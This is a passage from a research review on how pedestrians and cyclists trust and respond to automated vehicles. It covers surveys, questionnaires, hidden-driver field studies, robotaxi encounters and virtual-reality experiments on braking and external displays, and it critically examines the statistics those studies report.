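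Other people distrusted the cars because of what they had seen them do. Several had waited at a crosswalk, usually one without signals, while an automated vehicle drove past without stopping. Cyclists said cars passed them closer than the four feet Pennsylvania law requires, in one case only six inches away. One cyclist said a wing mirror hit them, which Uber denied. If these accounts are accurate, it was reasonable to be wary of the 2017 test cars, and a campaign to raise trust would have been the wrong remedy.

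Caution bothered some people as well. One respondent, who had learned to judge what aggressive drivers would do, found a "super-cautious" car hard to predict. Such complaints had faded by 2019, when people mostly called their encounters unremarkable. The remaining complaints were about local conditions. On Railroad Street, rails cross the road at a sharp angle, and cyclists have to swing out to cross them squarely or they may fall. Some riders felt that automated vehicles did not recognise this manoeuvre and, unlike most human drivers, did not hang back.

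In comments from 2019, several cyclists wrote that they rode extra carefully whenever they saw an automated vehicle, while others admitted that they often "test" how the car responds. Theorists predict both hanging back and taking advantage in the crossing game, and both reactions appeared among the same few hundred people.

Either reaction depends on recognising the car. In 2017 respondents were often unsure whether software or the person in the driver's seat was in control, and BikePGH considered it impossible to tell from the street. Two years later the group recommended that "the car and company should be easily identifiable". It also asked for incident reports and a place to send complaints, so its aim was largely accountability. A cyclist who has had a near miss needs to know whom to contact. Company markings would serve that purpose but would not show pedestrians whether the software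 was driving at that moment, which is what a marker lamp is for. The comments also hint at a drawback, since a label that helps nervous cyclists keep their distance also helps others find a car to test.

### A questionnaire for pedestrians

Polls with one or two questions cannot show why people answer as they do. So Deb, Strawderman and colleagues (2017), in *Development and Validation of a Questionnaire to Assess Pedestrian Receptivity*, wrote 16 statements about fully automated vehicles and surveyed 482 Americans aged 18 to 71 online. The statements covered five themes: attitude, social norms, trust, compatibility and system effectiveness. They then used principal component analysis, which groups statements that people tend to answer alike, to see how many separate things the questionnaire measured.

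Researchers found three scales in the Pedestrian Receptivity Questionnaire. They measure whether people expect the vehicles to be safe, how they expect to interact with them on the street, and how well they think the vehicles would fit into existing roads and traffic. A pedestrian who believes that the cars brake reliably but will handle the city's junctions poorly could score high on safety and low on compatibility. *French Adaptation and Validation of the Pedestrian Receptivity Questionnaire* (2022) presents a later French version.

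Trust was one of the questionnaire's themes, but it did not emerge as a separate scale. Perhaps people who have never encountered an automated vehicle do not distinguish between trusting it and thinking it safe. That would matter for any study that tries to measure the two separately.

### What predicts the intention to cross

Motamedi, Marcus and Pitts (2025) used the theory of planned behaviour in *Human-Centered Design for Connected Automation*. According to this theory, which Icek Ajzen set out in 1991, people act largely on their intentions, which are shaped by their attitude to the behaviour, the control they feel they have over it, and the social pressure on them. Motamedi and colleagues replaced social pressure with what they call social information, meaning how much a pedestrian relies on what other pedestrians are doing. An earlier study had found that the opinions of friends and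 family had no significant effect on crossing.

The survey's 212 participants, mostly in the US and with an average age of 29, were recruited through research contacts, social media and professional forums. They watched a two-minute video about Level 5 vehicles and rated a series of statements from 1 to 5. Average ratings were near the midpoint for feeling safe when crossing in front of such a vehicle (3.05), overall trust (2.91) and the belief that crossing would involve minimal risk (2.79). Participants firmly rejected only the idea of being distracted while crossing, which averaged 1.89.

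All three of the theory's factors predicted intention, but attitude was by far the strongest predictor. Its standardised coefficient was 0.65, meaning that people whose attitude was one standard deviation more favourable had an intention 0.65 standard deviations stronger, with the other factors equal. The coefficient was 0.24 for perceived control and 0.12 for social information. Perceived safety and trust affected intention indirectly in the model. Safety predicted attitude (0.54) and control (0.36), whereas trust predicted only attitude (0.21). Multiplying the coefficients along each path and adding the results gives a total effect on intention of about 0.44 for safety (0.54 × 0.65 + 0.36 × 0.24) and 0.14 for trust (0.21 × 0.65).

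Answers about safety and trust correlated at 0.845, which left little information for separating their effects, so the model's estimates don't show that safety matters three times as much as trust. The paper cites a standard check for this problem, the Fornell–Larcker criterion, which requires the square root of the variance a factor captures in its own questions to exceed its correlation with any other factor. For trust that square root is 0.83, which is below 0.845, so the questionnaire fails the check, although the paper reports that it passed.

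The strong result for attitude is also less informative than it looks. In Ajzen's theory, the relevant attitude is toward the behaviour, here crossing the road, but Motamedi and colleagues asked whether the vehicles were a good idea and would make roads safer. It is hardly surprising that people who approve of automated vehicles were willing to cross in front of them, and the result may reflect one general feeling that influenced all their answers.

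People who thought automated vehicles would fit in well with ordinary traffic relied more on other pedestrians, although the researchers had predicted they would rely on them less. If this result holds up, one confident person stepping off the kerb could lead others to follow even after automated vehicles have become routine.

### Pedestrians who expect the car to stop

Surveys about risky crossings give even less support to the case for low trust. Motamedi and colleagues summarise a 2022 study by Zhao and colleagues, *Predicting pedestrians' intention to cross the road in front of automated vehicles*, as finding that participants generally had a favourable opinion of fully automated vehicles and expected them to yield more readily. According to the summary, this belief led to riskier behaviour around the vehicles. That is a strong causal claim for a study of intentions, because people who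 like taking risks may also like new technology. But the result is in the direction Millard-Ball's argument predicts, and the opposite of what one would expect from the polls about riding.

Ye, Che and colleagues (2026), in *Wait or cross?*, came closer to observing an actual decision. They combined a questionnaire with virtual-reality videos in which 603 people chose when to cross in front of a platoon of automated trucks, a convoy that drives with short gaps. On average, participants let five gaps pass and accepted one of 5.35 seconds. Perceived risk had the greatest influence on the gap they chose, and those who trusted the trucks more saw less risk in crossing. People who often broke traffic rules accepted smaller gaps, while those who were considerate to other road users waited for larger ones. Some apparent overtrust in automated vehicles may therefore be recklessness that the person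 would show in front of any truck.

These findings do not contradict AAA's, because a person can be afraid to hand over control as a passenger and still be quite sure, as a pedestrian, that an automated vehicle that drives cautiously will brake.

### What stated intention leaves out

Answers on a five-point scale are too coarse to capture differences in belief that matter when deciding whether to cross. Two pedestrians might both agree that crossing involves minimal risk even though their estimates of the car's failure rate differ a hundredfold, which is enough to reverse the best choice in the crossing game. A general intention to cross also leaves out the car's distance and speed when the person would step out, although these determine whether the car can stop.

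People are also unreliable when they describe their own crossing, as the windscreen experiments showed, and there is little reason to expect them to be more accurate about a vehicle they have only imagined. Motamedi and colleagues' participants rated their experience of fully automated vehicles at 1.67 out of 5, and even that overstates it, since the robotaxis on the streets are Level 4, which is short of full automation.

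Trust can also change after a person encounters a real automated vehicle, so some researchers measure it both before and after. Researchers cannot tell from a survey alone whether people trust automated vehicles too little or too much, because that depends on how the vehicles behave. For example, a trust rating of 3 out of 5 would be too high for a car that ignores crosswalks.

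## Field experiments with hidden drivers and with real automated vehicles

In a field experiment, researchers send a car past people in the street and record how those people behave, so the results do not depend on how well people imagine the encounter. Suitable cars used to be hard to find. When researchers at Stanford University began in 2015, California required a human operator in the driver's seat of every automated test vehicle, and pedestrians would have taken that person for the driver. The researchers therefore used an ordinary car and hid its driver. Such experiments are called hidden-driver studies, or sometimes ghost-driver or Wizard-of-Oz studies.

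### How to hide a driver

*Ghost Driver* (Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues, 2016) describes the method in enough detail for other teams to copy. The team shaped wire mesh like a car seat, stiffened it with papier-mâché and put a normal seat cover over it, with black see-through fabric around the head. The driver wore this as a costume, along with black clothes and gloves, and held the bottom of the steering wheel so that nobody outside could see the driver's hands. The car was an electric Volkswagen Golf. As props, the team added roof sensors and stickers that read "Stanford Autonomous Car".

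The driver practised the course without the costume, got used to wearing it in a quiet waiting area, and then drove the course in it when no pedestrians were about. The car had to reach the crossing just as a pedestrian did, which was hard to arrange, so a coordinator watched people approach and radioed their direction, speed and distance to the driver. Four cameras recorded each encounter, one beside the rear-view mirror, two on the roof and one across the street.

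Interviewers then stopped the pedestrians and asked up to nine questions of those who agreed to take part. They began with an open question about what had happened and, to avoid prompting people, did not mention the missing driver until the sixth question. But they explained the purpose of the study before asking anything, which may have made this precaution less effective.

The costume is good enough to fool someone who glances at the car for a few seconds and crosses, but not someone who comes up close. According to Vice, a television reporter knocked on the van's window during a Ford study in Arlington, Virginia, and saw hands and legs sticking out of the driver's seat. *On face value* (Large, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), the most recent of these studies, reports that a group of students walked up to the side of the car and noticed the driver's arms.

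A more serious limitation is that a human is still driving. Rothenbücher and colleagues would have liked their driver to imitate an automated car, but they had only anecdotes about how such cars drove, for example that they were slow. A hidden-driver study therefore tests how people respond to an apparently empty driver's seat when the car still moves like one driven by a careful person. It cannot show how pedestrians would cope if automated vehicles braked or edged forward in unfamiliar ways.

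### What pedestrians did

The Stanford team filmed 67 people on three days at two places on campus. Of these, 49 were at a car park exit that crosses a pavement, where pedestrians have the right of way, and 18 were at a traffic circle busy with cyclists. Only two clearly avoided the front of the car by walking around it. Both did so on the second day, when the driver had instructions to approach faster, stop later and then briefly start again just as the pedestrian was about to cross. Some others slowed down or stopped when the car restarted, but the paper gives no count.

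Of the 30 people interviewed, 24 had noticed that there was no driver and 26 thought the car was driving itself. They were forgiving of its behavior. One said that a human driver who crept forward like that would have got "a really negative reaction", but an autonomous car was an interesting concept. The figures probably overstate how many people notice an empty seat in ordinary traffic, because the car carried large labels, the driver accelerated to attract attention, and people who found the car interesting had more reason to stop for an interview. The team also did not film ordinary cars for comparison, so the study cannot show whether pedestrians were more hesitant than usual.

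A later Stanford study did make that comparison. Moore, Currano and colleagues (2019), in *The Case for Implicit External Human-Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicles*, report that every pedestrian crossed in front of their hidden-driver car, although it gave no signal beyond slowing and stopping. Some were surprised by the car, and others noticed nothing unusual. According to a follow-up that used these encounters as a baseline, *Sound Decisions* (Moore, Currano and Sirkin, 2020), the team drove a Toyota Prius back and forth over a campus crosswalk without a stop sign and met 72 pedestrians, 41 of whom gave interviews.

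The number of pedestrians who hesitated, meaning that they slowed or stopped before stepping out, is more informative than the fact that all 72 crossed. Almost anyone who wants to get to the other side will cross once a car has stopped. When the car reached the crosswalk first, fewer than 3% of people hesitated, whatever kind of car it was. When the pedestrian got there first, 39% hesitated in front of the hidden-driver car and 27% in front of ordinary cars that the researchers filmed at the same place.

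The difference of 12 percentage points was not statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out a real effect. Only some of the 72 encounters with the hidden-driver car and the 155 with ordinary cars were of this kind, and even if all of them had been, the margin of error would have been about 13 points either way. A summary accompanying the team's video, *Visualizing implicit eHMI for autonomous vehicles* (2019), describes "little hesitation", which is fair for people who met a car that had already stopped, but not for those who had to judge whether it would stop.

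In the follow-up, the Prius played a synthetic motor sound that fell in pitch as it slowed. The 43 people interviewed rated the encounter as more comfortable (by 0.39 points on a five-point scale) and the car's intention as clearer (by 0.49 points) than people in the earlier study had. When asked, only 27% said the sound differed from a normal car's. The sound may have caused the improvement, but the researchers ran the two conditions at different times, so something else may also have changed.

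Hidden-driver studies elsewhere found stronger reactions. Li, Currano and colleagues (2020), in *On-Road and Online Studies to Investigate Beliefs and Behaviors*, observed 130 pedestrians in the Netherlands and concluded that people changed their behaviour around the car. Groups looked at it for longer than people on their own did. Large and colleagues mention two other experiments. In one, by Rodríguez Palmeiro and colleagues, some people felt less safe and chose to cross behind the vehicle. In the other, in Mexico, some pedestrians played with the car to test its sensors. These findings are compatible with the Stanford ones if most people look harder at a driverless car and then cross anyway.

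### Whether people knew that nobody was driving

At the University of Nottingham, Large and colleagues filmed 520 pedestrians, far more than the Stanford teams did. A hidden driver drove a Nissan Leaf past three zebra crossings and an unmarked crossing point, and gave way to everyone. Four pedestrians crossed behind the car, and more than 80% kept up their pace as they crossed.

The Nottingham experiment may not show that British students trust driverless cars, because many of them may not have realised that the car seemed to have no driver. Of the 64 people who answered a questionnaire, 33 said they believed the car was driving itself, 20 were unsure and 11 said it was not. The paper reports that the disguise worked on over 80%, but this includes those who were unsure. Only about half were convinced, compared with 26 of 30 at Stanford, where the car, unlike the one in Nottingham, had stickers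 labelling it as autonomous. On film, 47 pedestrians gestured thanks to the apparently empty seat, perhaps out of habit or because they assumed somebody was there.

This uncertainty weakens the studies as evidence about trust in automation. A person who crosses calmly because they never noticed the empty seat is trusting a car that slowed down, as they would any other car. In *Sound Decisions*, interviewers asked people whether they had thought a human was driving. Those who thought so and those who thought the car drove itself gave similar ratings for comfort and for how clear the car's intention was. The groups were small, but the result fits the evidence that pedestrians mostly judge a car by its movement and can rarely see the driver well.

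### Signals in real traffic

Two carmakers wanted to know whether lights or displays on the outside of a car would help. Ford (2017) and the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute considered written messages, which require everyone to read the same language, and symbols, which people tend not to recognise. They chose instead a light bar on the windscreen of a Transit Connect van with a hidden driver. A steady white light meant the van was driving itself, two white lights moving from side to side meant it was about to yield, and rapid blinking meant it was about to pull away. Axios' *Undercover 'driverless' car tests light signals for pedestrians* (2017) describes the study as part of Ford's effort to create a standard visual language for automated vehicles.

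The van covered about 1,800 miles in and around Arlington during August 2017, and its driver used the signals more than 1,650 times, including in car parks and garages and on airport roads. Shutko and colleagues presented results in 2018. According to de Winter and Dodou, pedestrians did not look at the van more often when it was signalling, and some people mistook the lights for sensors. Ford told Smart Cities Dive that the signals "did not encourage any unsafe behavior by other road users". That is reassuring, but lights that attracted no extra glances were unlikely to change anyone's behaviour much.

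De Winter and Dodou report that Cefkin and colleagues (2019), researchers at Nissan, tested an external display in real traffic and found that pedestrians often did not notice it, because a busy street has many other things to look at.

In the Nottingham study, a second researcher sat in the back of the car, in plain view like a robotaxi passenger, and switched between three displays. A fourth condition had no display. One display showed an animated face that looked toward waiting pedestrians and smiled, with the words "I am giving way". Another showed a picture of a car and the words "Giving way". The third and most abstract was a strip above the windscreen on which a light moved from side to side like an eye and then blinked.

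Of the 64 people who filled in the questionnaire, 43 had been waiting to cross. Only 17 of them had noticed the display before they decided to go, and 10 said it had influenced them. These figures may be too high, because the researchers deliberately approached people who had shown obvious interest in the car. When asked what information had mattered most, people mainly mentioned the car's speed, distance or position in the road, and 10 of the 62 answers mentioned the display. Nobody who had seen only the abstract light strip said it had affected their decision.

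The same people nevertheless wanted signals from automated vehicles in future. When Large and colleagues asked what such a vehicle should communicate, they asked for gestures, lights, sounds, text or eye contact in 25 of 35 answers. People may well like the idea of a signal even if they do not need one at an ordinary crossing. They may also have been thinking of harder situations than a zebra crossing with a car that always stops.

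The face was the most popular display and attracted the longest looks, 2.9 seconds on average compared with 1.9 seconds for the car with no display. People also took longer to cross in front of it, 8.5 seconds instead of 7.6. Large and colleagues attribute this to curiosity, and some people stopped to take photographs. Crowding is another possible explanation, because the crossings were evidently busier when the face was on. The team showed each display for about the same length of time, but 276 people met the face and only 71 to 99 met the car in each of the other conditions.

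### Watching a real automated vehicle in Bristol

Parkin, Crawford and colleagues (2022), in *Cyclist and pedestrian trust in automated vehicles*, used a real automated vehicle, a converted Land Rover with a safety driver aboard. They recruited 134 people who described themselves as mainly pedestrians, cyclists or drivers, and closed the campus roads of the University of the West of England to the public. The pedestrians and cyclists stood on the pavement and watched the vehicle turn into a side road, overtake a parked car and drive over a zebra crossing. Sometimes nobody else was on the road, and sometimes the vehicle had to give way to a member of the research team pushing a pushchair or riding a bicycle with a child trailer. After each of the seven events, all participants rated their trust in the vehicle from 0 to 10.

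Average trust ratings on the road were high, from 7.7 to 8.4, and did not differ significantly between pedestrians, cyclists and drivers. People trusted the vehicle more when they saw it wait for an oncoming cyclist before passing the parked car (8.2) than when it simply passed (7.7). But at the zebra crossing, trust was slightly lower when the vehicle stopped for a pedestrian (8.1) than when the crossing was empty (8.4). Parkin and colleagues suggest that seeing a pedestrian reminded people of what could go wrong.

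Participants also sat in a simulator that ran the same decision-making software through the same events. The researchers expected more trust there because the simulator posed no physical danger. Among the 76 people who completed both parts, ratings differed significantly for only two of the seven events, and both were lower in the simulator. The empty zebra crossing was rated 7.5 in the simulator and 8.5 on the road, and waiting for the oncoming cyclist was rated 7.9 and 8.3. The crossing was always the first event, and the researchers attribute its lower simulator rating to the noise and sudden acceleration at the start of the simulated drive.

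Parkin and colleagues conclude that researchers should be careful about relying on simulators alone, though one could equally read the results as fairly favourable to simulators. The comparison for pedestrians is hard to interpret either way, because they watched the vehicle from outside on the road but sat inside it in the simulator, so their viewpoint changed along with the technology. They also never walked in front of the real vehicle. Lee and See's definition of trust requires a person to be vulnerable, and someone watching from the pavement has little to fear, so the roadside ratings are closer to a judgment of how well the vehicle drove than to a measure of trust.

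### Twenty minutes among robotaxis in Guangzhou

In *The Formation of Trust in Autonomous Vehicles after Interacting with Robotaxis*, Chang, Yi and colleagues (2025) had people walk in front of real automated vehicles in real traffic. They used a zebra crossing about 15 metres long, without traffic lights, in a part of Guangzhou where commercial robotaxis operate. Each of the 33 participants spent 20 minutes crossing as often as they could among robotaxis, ordinary cars, buses and lorries. To make sure they met enough automated vehicles, the company Pony.ai supplied one that kept driving past. Each automated vehicle had a marker lamp on its roof.

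The participants lived nearby, and all but two were under 35. They completed a trust questionnaire before and after the crossings. At the end they also filled in the Pedestrian Receptivity Questionnaire, which has scales for safety, interaction and compatibility. A drone filmed the crossings from 50 metres up, but the paper's results come only from the questionnaires.

Chang and colleagues report that trust rose significantly, but their statistical model supports this less clearly than their summary suggests. The model predicts each person's trust from several factors, including timing (whether they answered before or after the crossings). Timing on its own was not significant (p = .2), but its combination with the interaction scale was (p = .01). Trust and receptivity were linked more strongly after the crossings than before. Each extra point on the interaction scale went with 0.69 more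 trust beforehand and 0.82 more afterwards.

The value of .2 does not show that trust stayed the same, because in a model of this kind the figure for timing alone applies to someone who scores zero on the interaction scale, which is impossible on a scale from 1 to 7. The paper does not give the average trust scores before and after, which would be much easier to interpret.

The printed coefficients are also inconclusive. The two slopes differ by 0.13, but the table gives the combined effect as −0.31 with a standard error of 0.34, which is far from significant. The 0.31 may be 0.13 with its digits swapped. Even with that correction, the table could mean that everyone's trust rose or that it fell among people who scored below about 4, depending on whether "before" or "after" was the model's baseline.

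A further problem is that Chang and colleagues measured receptivity only after the 20 minutes, although they interpret it as an impression that people brought with them and that experience then reinforced, in line with the idea that learned trust builds on a person's general disposition. Someone whose trust had just grown would naturally give more favourable answers about interacting with the vehicles. Two questionnaires filled in at one sitting also tend to agree better than two filled in before and after an experience. Either effect would strengthen the link between trust and receptivity even if receptivity had no influence on trust.

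The study also had no control group, such as people who spent 20 minutes crossing a similar road with only human drivers, so it can't show how much of any rise came from getting used to the crossing or the questions. The experimenters told participants that the Pony.ai car was fully unmanned, although a safety driver was sitting in the front. Participants who saw him might have felt safer or doubted what they had been told.

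The study also found that people who admitted to mistakes such as crossing without checking the traffic trusted automated vehicles more, as did people who were less inclined to give way politely. Chang and colleagues suggest that careless pedestrians learned to trust the vehicles because the vehicles responded safely to their carelessness. The final model does not support this explanation, because it contains no effect in which careless people's trust rose more than other people's during the experiment. Carelessness was linked to higher trust both before and after the experiment, so careless people apparently arrived with more trust. Similarly, Ye, Che and colleagues found that habitual rule-breakers accepted smaller gaps with simulated trucks.

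Even if trust did rise, it would still be unclear whether it became better calibrated. Greater trust would have been a reasonable response to what participants saw, because the automated vehicles behaved safely throughout and the safety driver never had to intervene. But 20 minutes was too short for participants to learn much about how often the vehicles fail. At a walking speed of 1.1 metres per second, nobody could have made more than about 90 crossings in that time, even without ever waiting for traffic. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 crossings without a failure.

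### Limits of staging encounters on real streets

On the street, researchers can observe people who are in a hurry, looking at their phones, following friends across or barely aware of the car, and who could really be hurt. Participants in a virtual-reality experiment know that a car is coming and that they are supposed to react to it. This difference probably explains why people overlook displays on real streets. Researchers can easily miss that problem when the display is the most interesting thing in an otherwise empty scene.

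However, cameras at a crossing mostly record people who cross, so the most distrustful pedestrians are the most likely to be missing. In Nottingham, six of the 43 questionnaire respondents who had been waiting said they crossed behind the car, took another route or changed their minds. The film shows only four such people among 520, and Large and colleagues suspect that the others never crossed and so were not counted. Someone who sees a driverless car from 50 metres away and turns down another street would not appear in any of these studies.

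Nearly all the hidden-driver studies described here took place on university campuses, where people are young, traffic is slow and an unusual-looking car is probably part of a research project. Most participants also encountered the car only once, so the studies can't show whether pedestrians would start to take advantage of it after a year of safe encounters.

Researchers also cannot let a car fail to stop for a member of the public. The boldest manoeuvre in these experiments was the brief restart at Stanford, and even that made two people walk around the car. Field experiments can therefore show how pedestrians respond to a vehicle that gives way, but not whether they would notice in time that a vehicle was not going to give way.

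## Laboratory experiments on vehicle movement, lights and displays

Researchers using a simulated car can include approaches in which the car does not stop, to test whether people hold back when they should. They can also repeat the same approach many times and change only the braking or the light. Most of the evidence that external signals help pedestrians comes from these experiments.

### The virtual kerb

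In the usual experiment, a participant wears a headset and stands beside a virtual street while cars approach, some of which yield. Each participant normally sees every combination of braking and display, so researchers can compare the same person's reactions rather than those of groups that may differ in boldness. Some laboratories project the street onto the walls of a room, and cheaper studies show videos on a screen.

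Participants may hold down a button for as long as they would feel safe crossing, which gives a continuous record throughout the vehicle's approach. They may also walk across, or steer themselves across with a hand controller, while a computer records when they set off. If vehicles arrive in a stream, researchers can record the gap each person accepts. Researchers usually measure trust by asking participants to rate how far they would rely on the vehicle to stop.

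Step-off times must be compared carefully because researchers start timing at different moments. In *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition*, Sun, Shi and colleagues (2025) start when the pedestrian first looks at the car, while other teams start when the car has stopped. A quick step is also good only if the car is yielding. *Uncertainty on Display* (2025) tested a car that displayed its confidence in its decision to yield. The car always stopped, so the experiment could measure comfort but not whether pedestrians would step out in front of a car that kept going.

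Virtual cars also cannot injure participants. *Hello, is it me you're Stopping for?* dropped one participant from the analysis because the car had hit that person in 17 of 18 trials of one kind. Sun and colleagues told participants to cross as quickly as possible while avoiding collisions, which makes crossing the street something of a contest.

### Braking as a signal

A car travelling at a constant 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) reaches a pedestrian 40 metres away in 2.9 seconds. Crossing a 3.5-metre lane at 1.4 metres per second takes 2.5 seconds. A pedestrian who sets off at once therefore clears the lane 0.4 seconds before the car arrives, which is a smaller margin than most people would want.

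If the car is going to yield, it needs about 32 metres to stop at a moderate braking rate of 3 m/s² (v²/2a = 13.9²/6). It can therefore travel another 8 metres, which takes 0.6 seconds, before it has to brake. During that time it looks the same as a car that will drive through.

Even after braking begins, a slowing car is hard to distinguish at first from one travelling at constant speed. After one second it has slowed to 39 km/h but is only 1.5 metres behind where it would otherwise have been, and pedestrians judge distance better than speed. The car takes 4.6 seconds to stop. A signal at 40 metres could show pedestrians that the car is yielding before its braking becomes obvious, but those who believed it could cross before the car had stopped, with only its brakes to protect them.

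The alternative is to make the vehicle's movement easier to read. *Toward a Holistic Communication Approach to an Automated Vehicle's Communication With Pedestrians* (Lau, Jipp and Oehl, 2022) reviews several studies of this. Dietrich and colleagues found that people set off significantly earlier when an automated vehicle braked defensively. Ackermann and colleagues found that people noticed braking sooner when it was harder. Hard braking is often late braking, though, and most of the people Zhou and colleagues interviewed said that an aggressive style would damage their trust. A car can avoid this by braking firmly while still well away from the crossing.

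Dey and colleagues tested gentle braking at 2.4 m/s², which began 45 metres from the pedestrian and ended 5 metres away. They concluded that it could improve safety when combined with a light showing the car's intention. Those figures fit a car travelling at 50 km/h. At 40 metres from the pedestrian, that car would already have been braking for 0.4 seconds, while the car in the example could still delay braking. The drawback for the passenger is that the car takes longer to stop.

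Pedestrians are more likely to think a car is yielding, and to start crossing, if it stops farther from the crosswalk, according to *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026), which draws on earlier crossing studies. They also take a slow approach as a sign of yielding, especially when the car is close.

A slow approach can instead discourage people from crossing when the car is farther away. The paper notes that, for the same time to arrival, some studies found people more willing to cross in front of faster vehicles. In one such experiment, by Tian and colleagues, 60 people stood in a room-sized simulator while two automated vehicles approached at 25, 30 or 35 mph. Participants accepted shorter time gaps at higher speeds. A three-second gap is 34 metres long at 25 mph and 47 metres long at 35 mph, so people who judge by distance will think the faster car leaves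 them more room. They may also wait for a slow robotaxi that gives them plenty of time to cross.

Lau and colleagues compared the effects of vehicle movement, size and light in an online experiment. They showed 149 people videos of a small car or a bus approaching at 30 km/h through a street space with no marked priority. Each video froze when the vehicle was 11 metres away, by which time a yielding vehicle had slowed to 2 km/h. On a scale from 1 to 7, average willingness to cross was 4.59 for vehicles that yielded and 2.46 for those that did not. Vehicle size made little difference, with averages of 3.59 for the car and 3.45 for the bus.

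A light band that began to pulse at 25 metres raised willingness from 2.82 with no light to 4.63. A steady light, which showed only that the vehicle was driving itself, gave 3.12. The pulsing light had about as large an effect when the vehicle drove on, which suggests that false signals could endanger pedestrians. Willingness was no higher than 4.59 for yielding vehicles, which is odd because at 2 km/h they would have needed 20 seconds to cover the remaining 11 metres. People may have expected a vehicle that had not quite stopped to speed up again.

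### A signal before the car slows

De Clercq and colleagues (2019) tested whether a display can inform pedestrians before a car visibly slows. Their virtual-reality experiment is one of 20 studies in Rouchitsas and Alm's review, *External Human–Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicle-to-Pedestrian Communication*. The 28 participants, whose average age was under 25, stood beside a two-way road with no zebra crossing and held down a button whenever they felt safe to cross.

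Cars the size of a Smart, a BMW Z4 or a Ford F150 pickup came round a corner at 50 km/h. A yielding car began to brake 35 metres from the participant, at 3.5 m/s², and stopped 7.5 metres away. It had no display or one of four on its front: a lamp that changed from green to cyan, a bar of light that moved from side to side, a line that curved into a smile, or the words "DON'T WALK" changing to "WALK". The display changed when the car was 50, 35 or 20 metres away, which was 1.1 seconds before it began to brake, as it began to brake, or 1.3 seconds afterwards.

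| Display | Share of the approach and stop for which people felt safe, yielding car | Share of the approach for which people felt safe, car that drove on | People who would feel safe to cross on seeing a picture of the yielding display (of 28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.3% | 18.9% | 3 |
| Front lamp | 74.0% | 18.5% | 18 |
| Moving light | 74.4% | 16.7% | 17 |
| Smile | 74.8% | 16.8% | 22 |
| Words | 76.2% | 20.1% | 27 |

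All four displays made people feel safe for longer when the car yielded. The gain was nearly 10 percentage points, or about 0.8 of the 8.4 seconds analysed, and was concentrated when the car was close. When a yielding car was 20 metres away, between 1 and 5 of the 28 participants felt safe if the display was absent or late, compared with between 11 and 20 if it had already changed. Earlier signals worked better. Participants felt safe for 79.3% of the time when the display changed at 50 metres, 75.8% at 35 metres and 69.5% at 20 metres.

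The displays saved time, but they had no significant effect when the car drove on. At full speed, a car showing "DON'T WALK" kept people back no better than one with no display. Vehicle size had a small effect: people felt safe for 20.3% of the approach with the Smart and 15.5% with the pickup.

The first time participants encountered each display, they felt safe for significantly longer with the words than with any of the other three. They learned the others within nine encounters, and averaged over all nine, the time they felt safe did not differ significantly between the four displays. Although the words were easy to understand, participants ranked them lowest of the four displays on average and the smile highest. Of the 28 participants, 23 ranked the car without a display last.

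The experimental conditions were unusually favorable to displays. Participants saw about 340 cars in half an hour, and only one in seven or eight yielded, so they had good reason to watch for the rare change of signal. The displays were always correct. Participants did not have to walk, and one wrote that the regular spacing of the cars sometimes revealed which would stop. The results are good evidence that people can learn to use an early signal when they are looking for it, but they cannot show how many people on a street would look for one.

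People who come to rely on a signal may also do worse without it. Petzoldt and colleagues filmed a car with a green brake light on its front and asked people to say as fast as they could whether it was slowing. They answered faster with the light than without it. But Rouchitsas and Alm report that once people were used to the light, they became slower to notice braking when it was missing. If only some cars on a street have such a light, pedestrians could find it harder than they do today to tell whether the others are braking.

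### A display that can stay off

Sun and colleagues tried to show a message only when it would resolve something. Their software estimates from movement who is likely to go first. It begins with the time T that the car needs to reach the point where the paths cross, then works out the acceleration the pedestrian would need in order to arrive there at the same moment:

a = 2(d − vT)/T²

Here d is the pedestrian's distance from the crossing point and v their walking speed. Suppose the car is 20 metres away and travelling at 7 metres per second, so that T is 2.9 seconds, and the pedestrian is 3 metres away and walking at 1.4 metres per second. At that pace they would cover 4 metres in that time, so a is about −0.25 m/s². They would have to slow down to reach the crossing point when the car does, which suggests they will go first. A large positive value suggests they will wait.

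The software makes the same calculation from the pedestrian's side to estimate what the car's movement implies. Sun and colleagues trained it on 275 encounters that drones filmed at junctions without traffic lights, and it correctly identified who went first about 95% of the time. If the two estimates agree, the display stays off. If the car and the pedestrian both seem about to wait, or both seem about to go, the car shows "WALK" or "DON'T WALK".

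In the virtual-reality test, 32 people crossed in front of a car that approached at 25 km/h with no display, a message that always appeared at 25 metres, or the adaptive message. When the car yielded, they set off an average of 6.9 seconds after first looking at it if it had no display, 5.4 seconds if it had the fixed message and 4.8 seconds if it had the adaptive one. People clearly set off sooner with either display than with none. The 0.65-second difference between the displays is too small to be statistically significant, judging by the averages and spreads the paper prints. The evidence on hesitation is less reliable, because the paper gives the adaptive display's average as 3.45 seconds in a table and 2.63 in the text.

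The adaptive display's main advantage over the fixed message may be that it drew less of people's attention away from other traffic. Participants rated their attention to the rest of the traffic at 7.3 out of 10 with no display, 6.3 with the fixed message and 7.0 with the adaptive one. With the adaptive display, they also looked at the automated car for less time. A human-driven car was coming the other way. When the automated car did not yield, people left an average margin of 2.9 seconds from this second car with the fixed message and 3.3 seconds with the adaptive one.

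The adaptive display appeared in every trial in which the car yielded, but in only 17 of the 32 trials in which it drove on. People apparently found it easier to tell when a car was going to drive on than when it was going to stop. This agrees with de Clercq and colleagues' finding that displays did not help when the car drove on, and with the braking example, in which it is hard to tell at first that the car is yielding.

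### Trust and the gaps between trucks

Displays might work by raising trust, but the relationship between trust and crossing is not simple. The truck-platoon survey by Ye and colleagues provides the largest set of figures on this. Participants watched a virtual-reality video online, not in a headset. In the video, nine automated trucks passed at 20 km/h on a single-lane road, with gaps that grew from 2 to 9 seconds. Each participant pressed a button at the last moment they felt safe to cross.

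Trust in the trucks had no direct effect on the accepted gap (standardised coefficient −0.02) and affected it only through perceived risk. One standard deviation more trust went with 0.17 standard deviations less perceived risk, and one standard deviation more perceived risk went with a gap 0.49 standard deviations longer. The indirect effect, the product of the two, is very small, with one standard deviation more trust shortening the gap by about 0.08 standard deviations.

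Because the gaps only got longer, the gap a participant accepted also measured their patience. Once participants noticed the pattern, they could be sure that waiting would bring a longer gap, which pedestrians in real traffic cannot. About 10% of participants accepted a gap of 3 seconds or less. Crossing a 3.5-metre lane at 1.4 metres per second takes 2.5 seconds, so they would have had at most half a second to spare. About 40% of participants had professional experience in transport, so their trust in trucks may be unusually well informed.

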